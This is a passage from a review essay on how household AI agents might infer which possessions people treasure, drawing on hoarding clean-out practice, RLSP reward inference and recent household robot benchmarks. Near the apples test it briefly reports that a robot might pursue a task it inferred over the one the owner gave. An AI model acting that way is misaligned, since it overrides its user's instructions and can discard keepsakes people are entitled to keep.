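The researchers compared only three halls with three others, so some of this difference could come from existing differences between the halls. The totals also don't show how many of the extra items were keepsakes. Five laboratory experiments offered a partial explanation. People felt they would lose some of their identity by giving up a sentimental possession, and preserving the memory reduced that feeling.

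This is consistent with the earlier argument that a photograph cannot replace a treasured mug. A photograph probably helps most with objects like the basketball shorts, which the owner keeps mainly as a reminder. The students also chose which of their own things to part with, so the experiments give an agent no reason to photograph an object and discard it without asking. Photographs don't suit everyone, and one person quoted by the mental health charity Mind (2022) expected that taking photos would just create "five objects not just one".

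### When relatives disagree

The people sorting a home often have different ideas about what should happen to its contents. In one of the toolkit's examples, a landlord offers to pay for a clean-out and the tenant, Asher, agrees on condition that they have a say in what goes, but on the day the landlord gives all the orders. The toolkit recommends speaking to the client alone beforehand and having someone there to intervene on the client's behalf. An agent could face the same situation if the person who paid for it or set up its account asked it to clear another resident's room.

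Disputes can be harder when several people have a reasonable claim. The University of Minnesota's extension service runs a programme called *Who Gets Grandma's Yellow Pie Plate?* about untitled property, meaning belongings such as tools, photographs and kitchenware that, unlike a house or car, have no ownership document. The programme encourages families to discuss these belongings early, agree on what they would consider fair, and decide how to handle conflict before it starts. It also encourages them to recognise that the same object can mean different things to different relatives.

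Dividing belongings fairly could mean giving everyone the same number of things, things of equal price, or the things they care about most. Suppose two sisters inherit a clock worth $400 and a pie plate worth $5, and both want the plate. The sister who gets the clock would receive $395 more in value and still be disappointed. Pricing both objects correctly would not help them decide who should get the plate.

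The programme's advice draws mainly on what families have told researchers and educators about their experiences, so it is a good guide to what families argue about but weaker evidence that following it prevents arguments. Its advice on timing may be the most useful part for an agent, because while the grandmother is alive, she can explain why the plate matters and who she would like to have it. If the agent asks only after her death and acts on the first relative's reply, it may settle a dispute without knowing there was one.

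### People who cannot answer

About a third of the clients in the clean-out survey were away from home throughout, for example in hospital. Several providers visited these clients with photographs of their belongings and listed what the clients wanted to keep. It's much easier to recognise a sewing box in a photograph than to remember everything in a flat. The toolkit suggests asking about large categories first, so that someone who is ill does not have to make hundreds of separate decisions.

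Dementia makes this more difficult, because the person may no longer understand the choice or may answer differently each day. In another of the toolkit's examples, Aaliyah helps her elderly father sort his things once a week. When he begins to decline rapidly and may have to move into a care home, she wants to clear the house as quickly as possible. The toolkit advises the team to let him say what he wants under the new circumstances, if he can. If he can't, they should keep to the goals he set earlier and still clear only the areas that cause concern.

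In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 imposes similar duties on people who decide for someone else. They have to consider the person's past and present wishes and feelings and, where practicable, consult those who care for them. They also have to consider whether the person is likely to regain the ability to decide, and when. A patient who is confused by an infection may be able to answer in two weeks, so decisions about most of their wardrobe can wait. Someone with advanced dementia probably won't recover that ability, but may still show that a blanket matters to them now by reaching for it or becoming upset without it.

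Past and present wishes can conflict. A man who always called his old radio junk might now want it beside him all day, and it would be unkind to discard it because of what he used to say. Relatives can help with the history, but they can't fully stand in for the owner. Even healthy people on the home tours surprised their partners with the objects they chose. Even with caution and good records, a move to a care home means choosing what to leave behind, because one room can't hold the contents of a house.

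### Rules these fields share

People in these fields have arrived at similar rules. Some of these rules are supported by experiments or observation, while others come from the law or practitioners' experience.

| Working rule | Where people use it | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Let the owner choose which things go | Hoarding services and therapy | Kysow and colleagues found less apparent distress among clients who took more part, but this was not an experiment |
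| Remove only what creates a danger | Hoarding services | Providers saw clear safety gains from clean-outs, but nobody compared small clearances with large ones |
| Agree on categories in advance, and ask about anything they don't cover | Hoarding services | Practitioners' experience |
| Store things instead of destroying them | City clearances | Property law, although storage records show that owners seldom get things back |
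| Record what was removed and why | City clearances | Legal custom, with the Los Angeles case as a warning about editable records |
| Offer to preserve the memory | Donation drives | A field experiment and five laboratory experiments by Winterich and colleagues, all about owners' own decisions |
| Find a recipient who will value the object | Gifts and private sales | Interviews and observation |
| Discuss what is fair before dividing things | Families | Educators' advice and families' accounts |
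| Follow earlier and present wishes, and postpone what can wait | Care for people who can't decide | Law and professional custom |

Photographing belongings has the best experimental support, but it solves the smallest problem because it helps only owners who are already choosing what to give up. There is weaker evidence that letting owners choose improves outcomes, but outcomes are not the only reason for that rule. People are entitled to decide what happens to their belongings, even if a stranger's decision would distress them no more than their own.

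Kysow and colleagues' toolkit also tells teams to warn the client that the team will probably make mistakes, and to plan with the client how to deal with them. A team can apologise, search the bags still in the driveway and change the rules for the next room. None of this can recover an item once the lorry has left for the landfill, so the warning is most useful to a team that delays disposal.

Following these rules takes time. The average clean-out in the survey took about 40 person-hours to remove the clutter, not counting the planning or conversations beforehand. Gradual sorting, in which the owner takes full part in deciding what to keep, often takes several months of visits.

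## What can an agent infer from the way it finds a home?

A household agent could save some of the time it spends finding out what people want if the home already showed part of the answer. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) argues that it does. People keep changing a home to suit themselves, so by the time a robot arrives, the home already reflects much of what they want. The robot can therefore treat the home's state as evidence of their preferences, including ones they would never think to mention.

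Unmentioned preferences matter because a robot that maximises a reward function ignores everything the function leaves out. In the paper's main example, Alice asks a robot to go to a purple door and forgets to tell it not to break the vase in its way. The robot can still infer this. If Alice had wanted the vase broken, she would have broken it, and if she didn't care, she would probably have knocked it over at some point while crossing the room. The intact vase suggests she has been walking round it.

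Shah and Krasheninnikov (2019), in *Learning preferences by looking at the world*, explain the idea in terms of effort. Apples do not get into a basket by themselves, so a full basket near an apple tree suggests that Alice wants apples. But a vase gathers dust whether or not she wants it to, so a dusty vase is little evidence that she likes dust.

### From a room to a reward function

Shah and colleagues turned this idea into an algorithm called Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP). It starts with a reward function of the same kind as the toy score for the kitchen cupboard:

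r(s) = θᵀf(s)

This is the same weighted sum in shorter notation, with f(s) for the list of feature values in state s and θ for the list of weights. In the room with the vase, the features are the number of broken vases and whether someone is standing on a carpet or at a particular door. The robot knows the features but not the weights that Alice gives them.

Next, the algorithm needs a model of how Alice would behave if she had a particular set of weights. It assumes that she is noisily rational, meaning that she usually takes the better option but chooses almost at random when two options are about equally good. The probability that she takes action a in state s is

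π(a | s, θ) ∝ exp(Q(s, a; θ))

where Q is the total reward she can expect if she starts with that action.

The algorithm then calculates how likely Alice would be to leave the room as the robot found it. She could have done so in many ways, so it adds up the probabilities of all the pasts τ that end in the observed state s₀:

p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(τ | θ)

A past is a sequence of states and actions over a fixed number of steps, T. Its probability depends on where Alice started, what she chose to do and how the world changed in response. So the robot has to know how the world works. If it didn't know that broken vases stay broken, it couldn't infer from an intact vase that Alice had avoided breaking it.

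Finally, the algorithm looks for the weights that make the observed room most likely:

θ* = argmax ln p(s₀ | θ)

The agent finds the weights θ by adjusting them in small steps, each of which makes the observed state of the room a little more probable. Shah and colleagues also used a prior that keeps each weight near zero unless the room provides evidence for a different value.

An invented example shows how strong this evidence can be. Suppose Alice crosses the room five times, and each time she can walk through the vase or take a detour that lowers her reward by 1 unit. If she doesn't care about the vase, the model gives the detour a probability of 1/(1 + e) ≈ 27%, so the vase has about a 0.14% chance of surviving all five crossings. If breaking it would lower her reward by 4 units, the detour is better by 3 units and has a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻³) ≈ 95%. The vase then has about a 78%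 chance of surviving, more than 500 times its chance if she doesn't care about it.

### Vases, trains, apples and batteries

Shah and colleagues tested RLSP in gridworlds, small rooms made of squares in which a program can work through every possible state. They gave the robot a reward function that usually left out something Alice cared about, then added the weights that RLSP had inferred:

θ_final = θ_Alice + λθ_spec

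The number λ sets how much the robot's instructions count compared with what it inferred from the room.

The researchers compared RLSP with three other methods. One followed the instructions as given. Another penalised any change in the features from their starting values. The third, relative reachability, proposed by Victoria Krakovna and colleagues in 2018, penalised actions that made other states harder to reach than if the robot had done nothing. The researchers tuned the trade-off for every method.

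| Test | What the robot should do | Instructions only | Penalty on changed features | Relative reachability | RLSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase in the way | Reach the door without breaking the vase | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Toy train | Reach the door without breaking a vase or a moving train | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Apples | Go on collecting apples, without instructions | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
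| Batteries, easy | Reach the door and keep the train powered, as instructed | Succeeds | Succeeds if the penalty is small | Succeeds if the penalty is small | Succeeds |
| Batteries, hard | Do the same when the instructions mention only the door | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Distant vase | Reach the door without breaking a vase that Alice never passed | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

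In the toy train test, the robot that was penalised when features changed broke the train immediately, because a broken train stays in the same place. RLSP gave no weight to the train's position, since the train would have moved whatever Alice wanted.

The battery test shows how one trace can fit several motives. Alice started with two batteries and put one in the train. RLSP inferred that she wanted the train to run, but also that she disliked having batteries, because either preference would have left the room in nearly the same state. The mistake did no harm in this test, but in a home, an agent might conclude that someone who has given away a dead parent's coats doesn't want that parent's things.

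The robot found two apples in a basket that had been empty, and only RLSP led it to collect more. Shah and colleagues doubt that this is always desirable, because a robot might pursue a task it has inferred instead of the one Alice gave it. A robot that found a family's heart-shaped beach stones could similarly infer that the family wanted more and start bringing some home, although the family valued the particular stones they had found together on holiday.

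### The vase that Alice never passed

In the last test, the vase stands far from any route Alice would sensibly have taken, but directly in the robot's path. She would have left it intact whether she loved it or had forgotten about it. RLSP therefore gives broken vases a weight near zero, and the robot walks through the vase. The two rival methods that penalise change avoid breaking it, because they penalise the breakage without needing evidence about Alice.

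This failure occurs when the robot knows where Alice started. Shah and colleagues also ran the test with every starting point equally likely. Some of the simulated pasts then began at the purple door, from which Alice's shortest route would have gone through the vase. The intact vase was now evidence that she had avoided it, so the robot did not break it. The robot did better with less information about Alice only because the algorithm included chances to break the vase that she never had.

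*Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) repeated the test with a newer version of the algorithm. It describes the room as an example of what cannot be learned, since the vase's survival is hardly evidence of anything. On this view, a weight near zero is the right estimate, but it is a mistake to act as if the vase therefore doesn't matter.

A weight can be near zero because the evidence shows that Alice is indifferent or because there is no evidence either way, and a single best estimate of θ does not distinguish the two. Shah and colleagues also tried a sampling method that produces a range of plausible weights. A wide range would mean the robot is uncertain, and they suggest it could then be more cautious or ask Alice. But in their experiments they averaged the range into a single number, and did not pursue the method because it was slower and noisier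 than RLSP.

Lofts and drawers contain many objects like the distant vase. The semi-retired engineer's last circuit board survived for twenty years in a drawer, but any old cable next to it would have survived too. An agent that found both could not tell from their survival which one the engineer would miss.

### What later methods no longer need

RLSP had to consider every possible past, which is feasible only in very small worlds, and someone had to write its features by hand. Lindner and colleagues removed both requirements in Deep RLSP. One set of neural networks simulates backwards from the observed state, estimating what the person did just before and what the world was like then. The program then simulates forwards from these reconstructed starting points, using its current estimate of the reward function, and adjusts that function's weights until the forward simulations have the same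 features as the backward ones. Another network learns the features by turning each state into a list of 30 numbers from which it can rebuild the state.

In tests on simulated bodies, including a simplified cheetah, Deep RLSP learned to balance fairly well from a single state of the cheetah balancing on its front leg. Its results for running were mixed. It scored 5,730 when learning from one state to run backwards. A much simpler method, which rewarded the cheetah for keeping its features similar to the observed ones, scored 12,443, close to the 13,361 of a program given the true reward.

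The cheetah's state includes the speeds of its joints, which Lindner and colleagues say makes the task easier. These speeds are direct evidence of what the body was doing a moment earlier. A mug on a shelf gives no such evidence, because it is equally still whether someone placed it there lovingly last night or left it there without thought years ago.

Deep RLSP still needs a simulator of its world, and it looked back no more than ten steps because errors in the backward simulation build up. It also assumes that one person shaped everything, which Lindner and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic. The grandmother's perpetual calendar stayed in the study because the wife wanted it and her husband put up with it, and a single reward function for the house would not separate her wish from his tolerance.

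RLSP also treats the observed state as the end of Alice's plan, which would be a mistake if the robot found a half-packed suitcase. *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past* (Chandra, Chen and colleagues, 2023) drops this assumption. Its algorithm works backwards from a snapshot taken at any point along the way to infer the person's goal. It needed only 10 samples for each possible goal, while Chandra and colleagues report that an earlier model by Lopez-Brau and colleagues needed over 300,000. But the algorithm has to choose from a list of goals, such as three gems in different parts of a grid.

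To show how much people can infer from a static scene, Chandra and colleagues quote a story they attribute to Hemingway: "For sale: baby shoes, never worn." But the inference depends on the words. An agent that found the shoes in a drawer would see that they were small and clean, and might conclude that somebody bought the wrong size.

An agent can also treat the state of a home as if the person had chosen it from all the possible states. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) puts this choice in the same mathematical form as other evidence of what people want, such as their corrections and instructions, so a robot can combine them. This approach fits a carefully laid table better than a loft, whose contents nobody may ever have chosen as a whole.

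Other researchers reconstruct events without inferring a reward function. Tan, Yeo and colleagues (2022), in *Abductive Action Inference*, trained models to identify the actions that led to the scene in a single image. Jin, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *MARPLE*, asked models and people to identify who had caused a change in a simulated household. The models did worse than people, and GPT-4 had difficulty interpreting how the household had changed. Today's models are much stronger, but correctly identifying who put a box in the loft would still not establish whether that person would miss it.

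Researchers working on tidying have recently mostly studied how to infer where things should go. *Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go* (Fashae, Burke and colleagues, 2025) describes people's arrangements using four considerations: whether an object fits the space, is easy to reach if used often, is near related things, and is where people would expect it. A planner using these considerations produced arrangements close to those of the study's participants. The planner could presumably put a grandmother's ladle in the right drawer, but none of the four considerations would distinguish that ladle from a new one.

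*Abstention-Aware Personalized Object Rearrangement via Uncertainty-Guided LLM Assistance* (2026) observes that research on rearranging homes largely assumes that every object belongs there. A robot can do well in such research without learning what anyone treasures, because it never has to decide what to throw away. Preferences can also be missing from the options a system considers. *Inferring the Unspoken* (2025) prompts a language model to choose, from a list of all possible preferences, one that fits the person's past behaviour. If the list doesn't include keeping a broken mug for its history, the model cannot choose that preference.

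### Two mugs with the same features

Like the toy score for the cupboard, RLSP cannot distinguish identical objects if its features describe only what things look like and where they are. Suppose Alice has two identical mugs, one from her years in London and one from a supermarket, and one has to go in the bin. Every possible θ gives the same reward whichever mug she keeps.

Watching Alice choose between the mugs would not help. RLSP predicts her behaviour from the same reward function, so it gives her an equal chance of rescuing either one. Suppose she rescues the London mug on ten occasions when she could just as easily have rescued the other. RLSP assigns this a probability of (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.1 per cent, under every possible set of weights θ. Her choices are therefore no evidence for one set of weights over another, and RLSP treats even a strong preference as chance.

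A broken mug causes a different problem. Suppose the only relevant feature is the number of broken mugs. Alice is careful not to break her mugs, which suggests a negative weight for this feature. She has also kept a broken mug that she could easily have thrown out, which suggests a positive one. The algorithm can assign only one weight to account for both facts. If that weight is negative, the robot can improve its score by throwing the broken mug away.

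How a designer defines a feature can matter as much as what is in the room. When Lindner and colleagues tried the simple method of keeping features similar to the observed ones, the robot broke the first vase. The feature counted broken vases, and the method gave it no weight because the count was zero. The researchers think the method would probably have protected the vase if the feature had counted unbroken vases instead.

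### How much is it worth to know that someone kept a thing?

An agent can at least see that Alice still has the mug. Keeping an object, or retention, may be evidence that a person wants it. This evidence is weaker if people often keep things they don't treasure.

Suppose that 3 per cent of the objects in a home are treasured, and that over some period people keep 99 per cent of those and 90 per cent of everything else. These numbers are invented. The probability that a surviving object is treasured is then

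(0.03 × 0.99) ÷ (0.03 × 0.99 + 0.97 × 0.90) ≈ 3.3%

Survival has raised the estimate from 3 per cent to only 3.3 per cent, because nearly everything survives.

A house move is a harder test, since people have to pack, carry and find room for whatever they keep. If only 40 per cent of the other things survive it, the calculation becomes

(0.03 × 0.99) ÷ (0.03 × 0.99 + 0.97 × 0.40) ≈ 7.1%

Surviving the move more than doubles the estimated chance that an object is treasured, but most surviving objects are still ordinary. Of 1,000 objects, about 418 would reach the new house, and 388 of those would not be treasured. For survival alone to make an object as likely as not to be treasured, people would have to lose or discard about 97 per cent of the belongings they do not treasure. That might happen if they fled a flood with one bag, but not in an ordinary move.

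If each move were an independent test, surviving three would raise the estimate to about 32 per cent. But moves are rarely independent. A box that nobody unpacked after the first move can easily go into the van again, and its contents survive because nobody has looked at them.

An agent can also read too much into the fact that an owner has kept an object. Suppose it assumes that an owner who doesn't care about a broken toaster has a 1 per cent chance of throwing it out each week. The chance that the toaster survives five years is then 0.99²⁶⁰, or about 7 per cent. With the same starting figures for treasured objects, its survival would raise the estimated chance that it is treasured from 3 per cent to about 29 per cent. But the owner may still have the toaster only because they haven't thought about it in those five years.

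This problem arises in RLSP, which has to assume how long Alice has been acting. Shah and colleagues found that RLSP still learned what to leave alone when it overestimated the time, partly because it treats longer survival as stronger evidence that she cared. For a possession, how many times somebody considered discarding it matters more than how many years it has been in the house.

People also systematically put off sorting, like the participant who kept boxes of junk because going through them would take ages. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) argues that treating systematic departures from rational choice as random errors can lead to mistaken conclusions about what people want. Its model infers people's false beliefs and temptations together with their preferences. A household agent would similarly need to consider that Alice puts off sorting, but it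 may not be able to tell from looking at a box whether she is saving it or avoiding it.

An agent that overestimates how much people value the things they keep will at least protect keepsakes. Shah's *Extracting and Using Preference Information from the State of the World* describes a "status quo bias" in rewards inferred from the state of a home, because they tend to favour the home exactly as the robot found it. A robot that followed only such a reward would leave everything alone, including the broken mug.

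The protection weakens when Alice asks the robot to clear the cupboard, because the robot then has to weigh the inferred reward against her instructions. Lindner and colleagues had deliberately written bad instructions for their gridworlds, so they could adjust this balance until the robot behaved differently. But a household agent doesn't know whether Alice forgot about the mug or wants an empty cupboard. Shah proposes that the robot treat what it infers from the home as a starting belief and update it as it interacts with the person.

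### Would richer features or longer records repair this?

One could object that the two mugs are a problem only for a robot with poor features. A better robot could identify each object individually, record who brought it home and track it for years. Hu and colleagues mention methods that already combine objects' histories with people's actions to predict how people will use the objects next.

Such records would solve much of the problem. The London mug would no longer have the same features as its duplicate, so the agent could count Alice's ten rescues as evidence. It could also detect that a family adds to its shell collection after every holiday, or that someone unpacked one box on the first night in a new house and left the others taped up.

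Records would also help to rule objects out. If they allowed the agent to set aside 600 ordinary recent purchases from the 1,000 objects, and none of the 30 treasured ones, the share of treasured objects among the rest would be

30 ÷ 400 = 7.5%

This is slightly more than the agent would learn from an object surviving a move. The agent would have to revisit the list occasionally, because a recent purchase can become a keepsake.

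But if every object has its own feature, the agent needs separate evidence for each object's weight. Alice's care for the mug would not show how she feels about a box she never opens, so the weight for the box would stay near zero. The agent could instead let similar objects share evidence, but then it might treat the plush seal that its owner took to several internships as if it were as replaceable as the plush aubergine.

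A completely flexible reward function would have the opposite problem. Lindner and colleagues warn that if a network could learn any reward it liked from a single state, it might simply learn

R(s) = 1 if s = s₀, and 0 otherwise

A scoring rule could give the home full marks if it stays exactly as the robot found it and zero otherwise. This would protect every keepsake, but it would also count washing a cup as a loss.

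An agent that learns features automatically may still miss the ones that matter. In the gridworld tests, Lindner and colleagues had to supply the features themselves because the doors were just locations, with nothing distinctive for a network to pick out. A pebble from an important holiday may be just as hard to distinguish from the gravel in a plant pot.

A record also starts only when the agent arrives. A robot came to the home with the broken mug nearly twenty years after the job in publishing and the first kitchen. Old photographs or emails might fill in some of this history, but only if they showed or mentioned the mug.

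Even a complete record of events would leave out some of what gives objects their value. Jara-Ettinger and Schachner point out that reasoning about physical causes and other people's minds doesn't fully explain how people attach social significance to objects. One of their examples is the belief that a previous owner's moral qualities can taint an object. A robot could know who had worn a jumper, and when, without knowing whether Alice found its history comforting or unpleasant.

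Suppose that an aunt gives Alice two vases on the same day. Alice loves one and keeps the other out of politeness. She puts them on the same shelf, dusts them equally often and takes both with her when she moves. If love and politeness would lead her to do all this with equal probability, then

P(record | love) ÷ P(record | politeness) = 1

and the record leaves the agent's estimate where it was, whether it covers a month or thirty years.

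## What do household robots and assistants learn about personal belongings today?

No observer could learn how Alice values her two vases from watching her, because she treats them exactly alike. Most belongings offer more clues, and some homes are now getting robots that could observe them. One is NEO, a humanoid robot that 1X makes for household chores. Mielnik (2026), in *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*, expected it to be one of the first humanoid helpers in American homes at the end of 2026, for $20,000 or $499 a month. It was on sale by October, but a person in a virtual-reality headset was still operating it, according to Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026).

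### What NEO does with belongings

Merritt (2025), in *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you*, lists folding laundry, unloading the dishwasher and watering plants among the robot's chores. TechRadar's *You can pre-order this charming Neo Home Robot today* adds vacuuming, opening doors and fetching things. None of these chores requires the robot to decide what to throw away, but washing a dead person's jumper can still destroy its personal value.

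1X advertises that its household robot NEO has a memory that gives it continuity, and vision that can recognise ingredients on a kitchen counter and suggest dishes. Recognising an onion takes only general knowledge, but the robot would need to know something about the family to recognise a ladle as the grandmother's. Its memory would help only if somebody had mentioned the ladle or the robot had seen something that showed whose it was.

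When NEO doesn't know how to do a chore, its owner can schedule a session with what 1X calls an Expert. Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores* explains that these experts control the robot through headsets, and that the owner can choose which of the harder tasks they do. The owner must consent each time an expert connects, but that consent applies to the whole session and doesn't specify what may be done with particular objects. The operator is also a stranger to the household, and could not tell by looking at a broken mug that it matters to its owner.

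NEO's hands can sense touch and control their force, but Vargas argued in *Home robots can already walk* (July 2026) that the robot still needed reliable autonomy before it could handle everyday chores.

### Learning where things go

Two early systems for personalised tidying, *My House, My Rules* (2022) and TidyBot (2023), learned where particular people like their things put. *Inferring the Unspoken* covers a much wider range of habits. Its benchmark contains 290 preferences, of which 135 concern storage and ways of handling things, such as keeping perishables in the fridge. In each test, a model receives three demonstrations of a simulated person's behaviour, then a vague instruction in a new room. It has to work out which of the person's habits applies and plan accordingly.

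Error is the number of steps someone would have to add, remove or swap to turn the model's plan into the right one. Two of the stronger models scored as follows on the storage and handling preferences.

| Model and input | Plans directly from the demonstrations | States the preference first, then plans | Receives the correct preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro, video | 8.72 | 4.28 | 0.16 |
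| GPT-5.5, written records | 6.07 | 2.41 | 0.14 |

Both models planned almost perfectly once they knew the preference. For Gemini-3.1-Pro, failure to identify the preference accounted for

(4.28 − 0.16) ÷ 4.28 ≈ 96%

of the error that remained when it stated the preference first. Newer models have since replaced both, and would probably narrow this gap.

A model that became very good at inferring rules from demonstrations could still throw away a keepsake. If it watched someone bin a chipped plate, a cracked bowl and a glass with a broken stem, it could sensibly infer the rule "discard broken crockery". That rule would probably be right for nearly everything in the cupboard, but it would also lead the model to discard a damaged mug the owner had kept from their years in London, because the rule applies to a kind of object and the owner is attached to one particular mug.

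### Working out whose cup it is

A household agent also needs to know whom to ask about an object. Earlier robots usually depended on someone to tell or show them who owned what. In *COOL*, Huber, Hammele and Pirk (2026) built a system that infers who owns what by watching people use things.

The robot first has to recognise that the mug it sees today is the one it saw yesterday. COOL turns each sighting into a list of numbers that describes the object's appearance, finds the most similar sightings in its memory, and groups these by object. Each candidate object then gets the score

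s = w × average similarity + (1 − w) × best similarity

where w sets the balance between the two. COOL accepts the best candidate only if the match is close enough, rests on enough earlier sightings and beats the runner-up by a set margin. Two identical mugs would score about equally, so if the robot lost track of them, it probably could not tell them apart this way. This is a practical obstacle to keeping separate records for the London mug and its supermarket double.

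Next, a model that combines vision and language examines people and objects that appear together and records who did what with which object, where and when. If someone asks who owns a mug, a language model reads these records and gives one of three answers: one particular person owns it, several people share it, or the owner is unknown. Drinking from a mug is stronger evidence of ownership than holding it, and sitting near it is very weak evidence. COOL keeps no fixed list of owners, so its answer can change as the records build up.

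Between requests, the robot chooses where to watch. It favours rooms where people often handle things or where things often change, which would keep it in the kitchen. It also favours rooms it hasn't checked for a while, so it might eventually go to the loft, where it would see closed boxes.

Huber and colleagues tested COOL's reasoning on an invented day in an office. A language model wrote the log of what the robot had supposedly seen, and people corrected whatever was implausible. COOL answered 89 per cent of the 79 questions correctly, including every question about ownership. Without the records of people handling things, it got only 33 per cent of the ownership questions right, and three simpler methods got none. Because the log replaced the robot's cameras, the perfect ownership score shows how well COOL reasons from good records, but not how well it could collect them in a cluttered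 home. Huber and colleagues also ran COOL on a four-legged robot in a real office.

Handling is good evidence of ownership because people mostly use their own things, but it is weaker evidence of personal value. COOL would soon learn about a mug that someone drinks from every morning but might happily replace. It would collect no records of a broken mug that nobody takes out of the cupboard, even if its owner treasures it.

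Other researchers simply tell the robot who owns what. *PersONAL* (Ziliotto, Akkara and colleagues, 2025) contains over 2,000 test episodes set in more than 30 realistic virtual homes. Each gives the robot a description such as "the upper kitchen cabinet belongs to Linda" and a request to find a named person's object. In one kind of test, the robot has 500 steps to get within a metre of the object. In the hardest episodes, people own several things and share some of them. For example, one fireplace belongs to both Brycen and Roman. The systems tested did much worse than people.

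The researchers assigned these owners, and nothing in the simulated homes explains the assignments. A robot that passed every episode would have shown that it could remember a name and find a cabinet, but it would have learned nothing about why Linda might care about her cabinet.

### The gift from grandma

An owner can also tell a machine why something matters. *Embodied Agents Meet Personalization* (2025) tests whether a robot can remember such a remark and use it later, in 438 episodes across 12 simulated scenes. In the first stage, the instructions describe an object and include a personal fact about it, such as that it was a graduation gift from the speaker's grandmother. In the second stage, the robot gets the same task, but the speaker mentions only the personal fact. The researchers placed similar objects nearby, such as a red cup next to a blue target cup, so that the robot could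 not succeed just by recognising a cup.

The table gives the percentage of tasks that each model completed.

| Model | Full instructions | One memory needed | Two memories needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 85.1 | 63.9 |
| Claude-3.5-Sonnet | 94.0 | 63.7 | 33.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70b | 90.0 | 66.7 | 8.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-7b | 53.2 | 27.4 | 5.6 |

These models date from 2024 and today's are much stronger, so the pattern of results is more informative than the scores. The models had little trouble with facts about single objects but did much worse with routines that involved several objects and places. They also often relied on common sense instead of what the person had told them. A robot that did this could throw out a broken mug that its owner had said was a keepsake.

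The test made finding the right memory easier than it would be in a home. The researchers gave the robot five stored memories at a time and made sure the right one was always among them. In a home, the remark about the grandmother might be one of thousands. Mistakes were also easy to undo, because the tasks only involved moving things. If the robot forgot, it would put the wrong cup on the table, and the owner could put it back.

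Software assistants can also pick up facts from photographs. In *Personal Visual Memory from Explicit and Implicit Evidence*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) created ten fictional people with 1,718 images and 696 multiple-choice questions. Some questions ask about a person or possession that appears repeatedly. Others require an inference, such as concluding from a scratching post in the background that the user owns a cat. The images include traps, such as a friend's living room that the assistant could mistake for the user's.

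Their own system, VisualMem, marks a picture as pending if it can't tell whose room or possession the picture shows, and returns to it when a later conversation makes this clearer. This would be useful in a household agent. VisualMem did substantially better than systems that reduce each picture to a caption. But the fictional users average only 5.8 possessions and pets each, far fewer than a real home contains.

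None of this helps an assistant decide which photographs it may delete. Most of the benchmark's conversations are distractors, which the assistant should mostly ignore because they reveal nothing it will need later. But an owner may treasure a picture that is just as uninformative. A blurred photograph of an empty beach, for example, might not help answer any question about the person who took it and still be the only one from that holiday.

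### When the rubbish comes with a label

Researchers have begun to test robots on chores that include throwing things away. *RobotAgentBench* (Mao, Cao et al., 2026) rebuilds a real home in simulation and varies it to make 50 layouts. In one scenario, the robot has to tidy a room without being given a list of tasks. It must put belongings away, sort the waste into bins and clean any stains off the coffee table.

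The robot receives a written "household memory" of people's preferences, routines and storage places, so it does not have to discover what the household wants. It also does not have to judge what is worthless. The waste is items such as used cups, empty cans and snack wrappers. The belongings include a television remote, a wallet, a cap, a power bank and a green notebook. All are useful, and most would be easy to replace.

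In a separate test, the robot must touch the one recyclable item on a table. In one example, the instructions list metal cookie tins, dry cardboard, newspapers and clean glass containers as recyclable. That rule is reasonable for a recycling test, but some of these items can have personal value. Jo Stafford's mother kept the family snapshots in a biscuit tin, and many people have a newspaper from the day a child was born.

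Robots are much better at applying such rules than at doing the chores. The best system touched the right object in 80 per cent of the tests that required reasoning from supplied facts. In the tidying scenario, the best score was 20.7 per cent, with partial credit for unfinished tasks. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-6 Astra, scored 8.7 per cent on a matched set of open-ended scenarios in simulation and 6.0 per cent with a real robot. Most of the problems that Mao and colleagues identified were physical, such as movements that the robot's arms could not make. For now, clumsy handling is probably a greater risk to a treasured mug than a mistaken judgement about its worth. That will change as robots' hands improve, and these tests will not measure whether their judgement has improved too.

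### A woman and an open box

*Robot Values* (Han, Kim and Jo, 2026) comes closer to the problem of the broken mug. Its benchmark contains 8,707 artificial pictures of homes, each with several possible next actions for the robot. In one, the robot is clearing a storage area, sorting things into bins for donation or disposal. It has just come in with an empty bin, and a woman has stopped to look through personal mementos in an open box. The robot could carry on, wait or speak to her, and each choice prioritises a different value.

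An attentive guest would know not to take that box, because the woman's interest is obvious. The description given to the robot even calls the contents mementos. The case would be much harder an hour later, with the box closed and the woman downstairs.

Han and colleagues deliberately excluded most cases like that. Their instructions for generating scenes say that the difficulty must not rest only on "invisible preferences, long backstory, internal thoughts, private memories" or similar hidden facts. This makes sense for a test based on single pictures, because nobody could mark an answer that depended on something outside the frame. But the exclusion also removes the situation in which a household agent is most likely to destroy a keepsake. Only 2 per cent of the pictures show no people, although a robot would probably do much of its clearing while its owners were out.

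Han and colleagues tested ten fairly small models that roboticists use. Left to choose, the models tended to favour safety and fitting in with people's routines, and they gave little weight to privacy. When told to put first a value that conflicted with their own choice, they picked a suitable action only 13 to 25 per cent of the time, compared with about 20 per cent for random choice. An owner who told such a robot to put the family's feelings before efficiency could not rely on it to do so. Training on the benchmark improved one model's success rate on these conflicts from 18 to 78 per cent.

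RobotAgentBench includes rubbish and *Embodied Agents Meet Personalization* includes keepsakes, but neither includes both. PersONAL and COOL are about owners, and VisualMem is about facts. None of these tests is built around an object that looks worthless but is treasured by someone, and that the machine could throw away. Such a test would not be hard to design. Researchers could put two identical chipped mugs in a cupboard, give only one a history, and see what a robot does when someone asks it to make space.

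### Would months of watching be enough?

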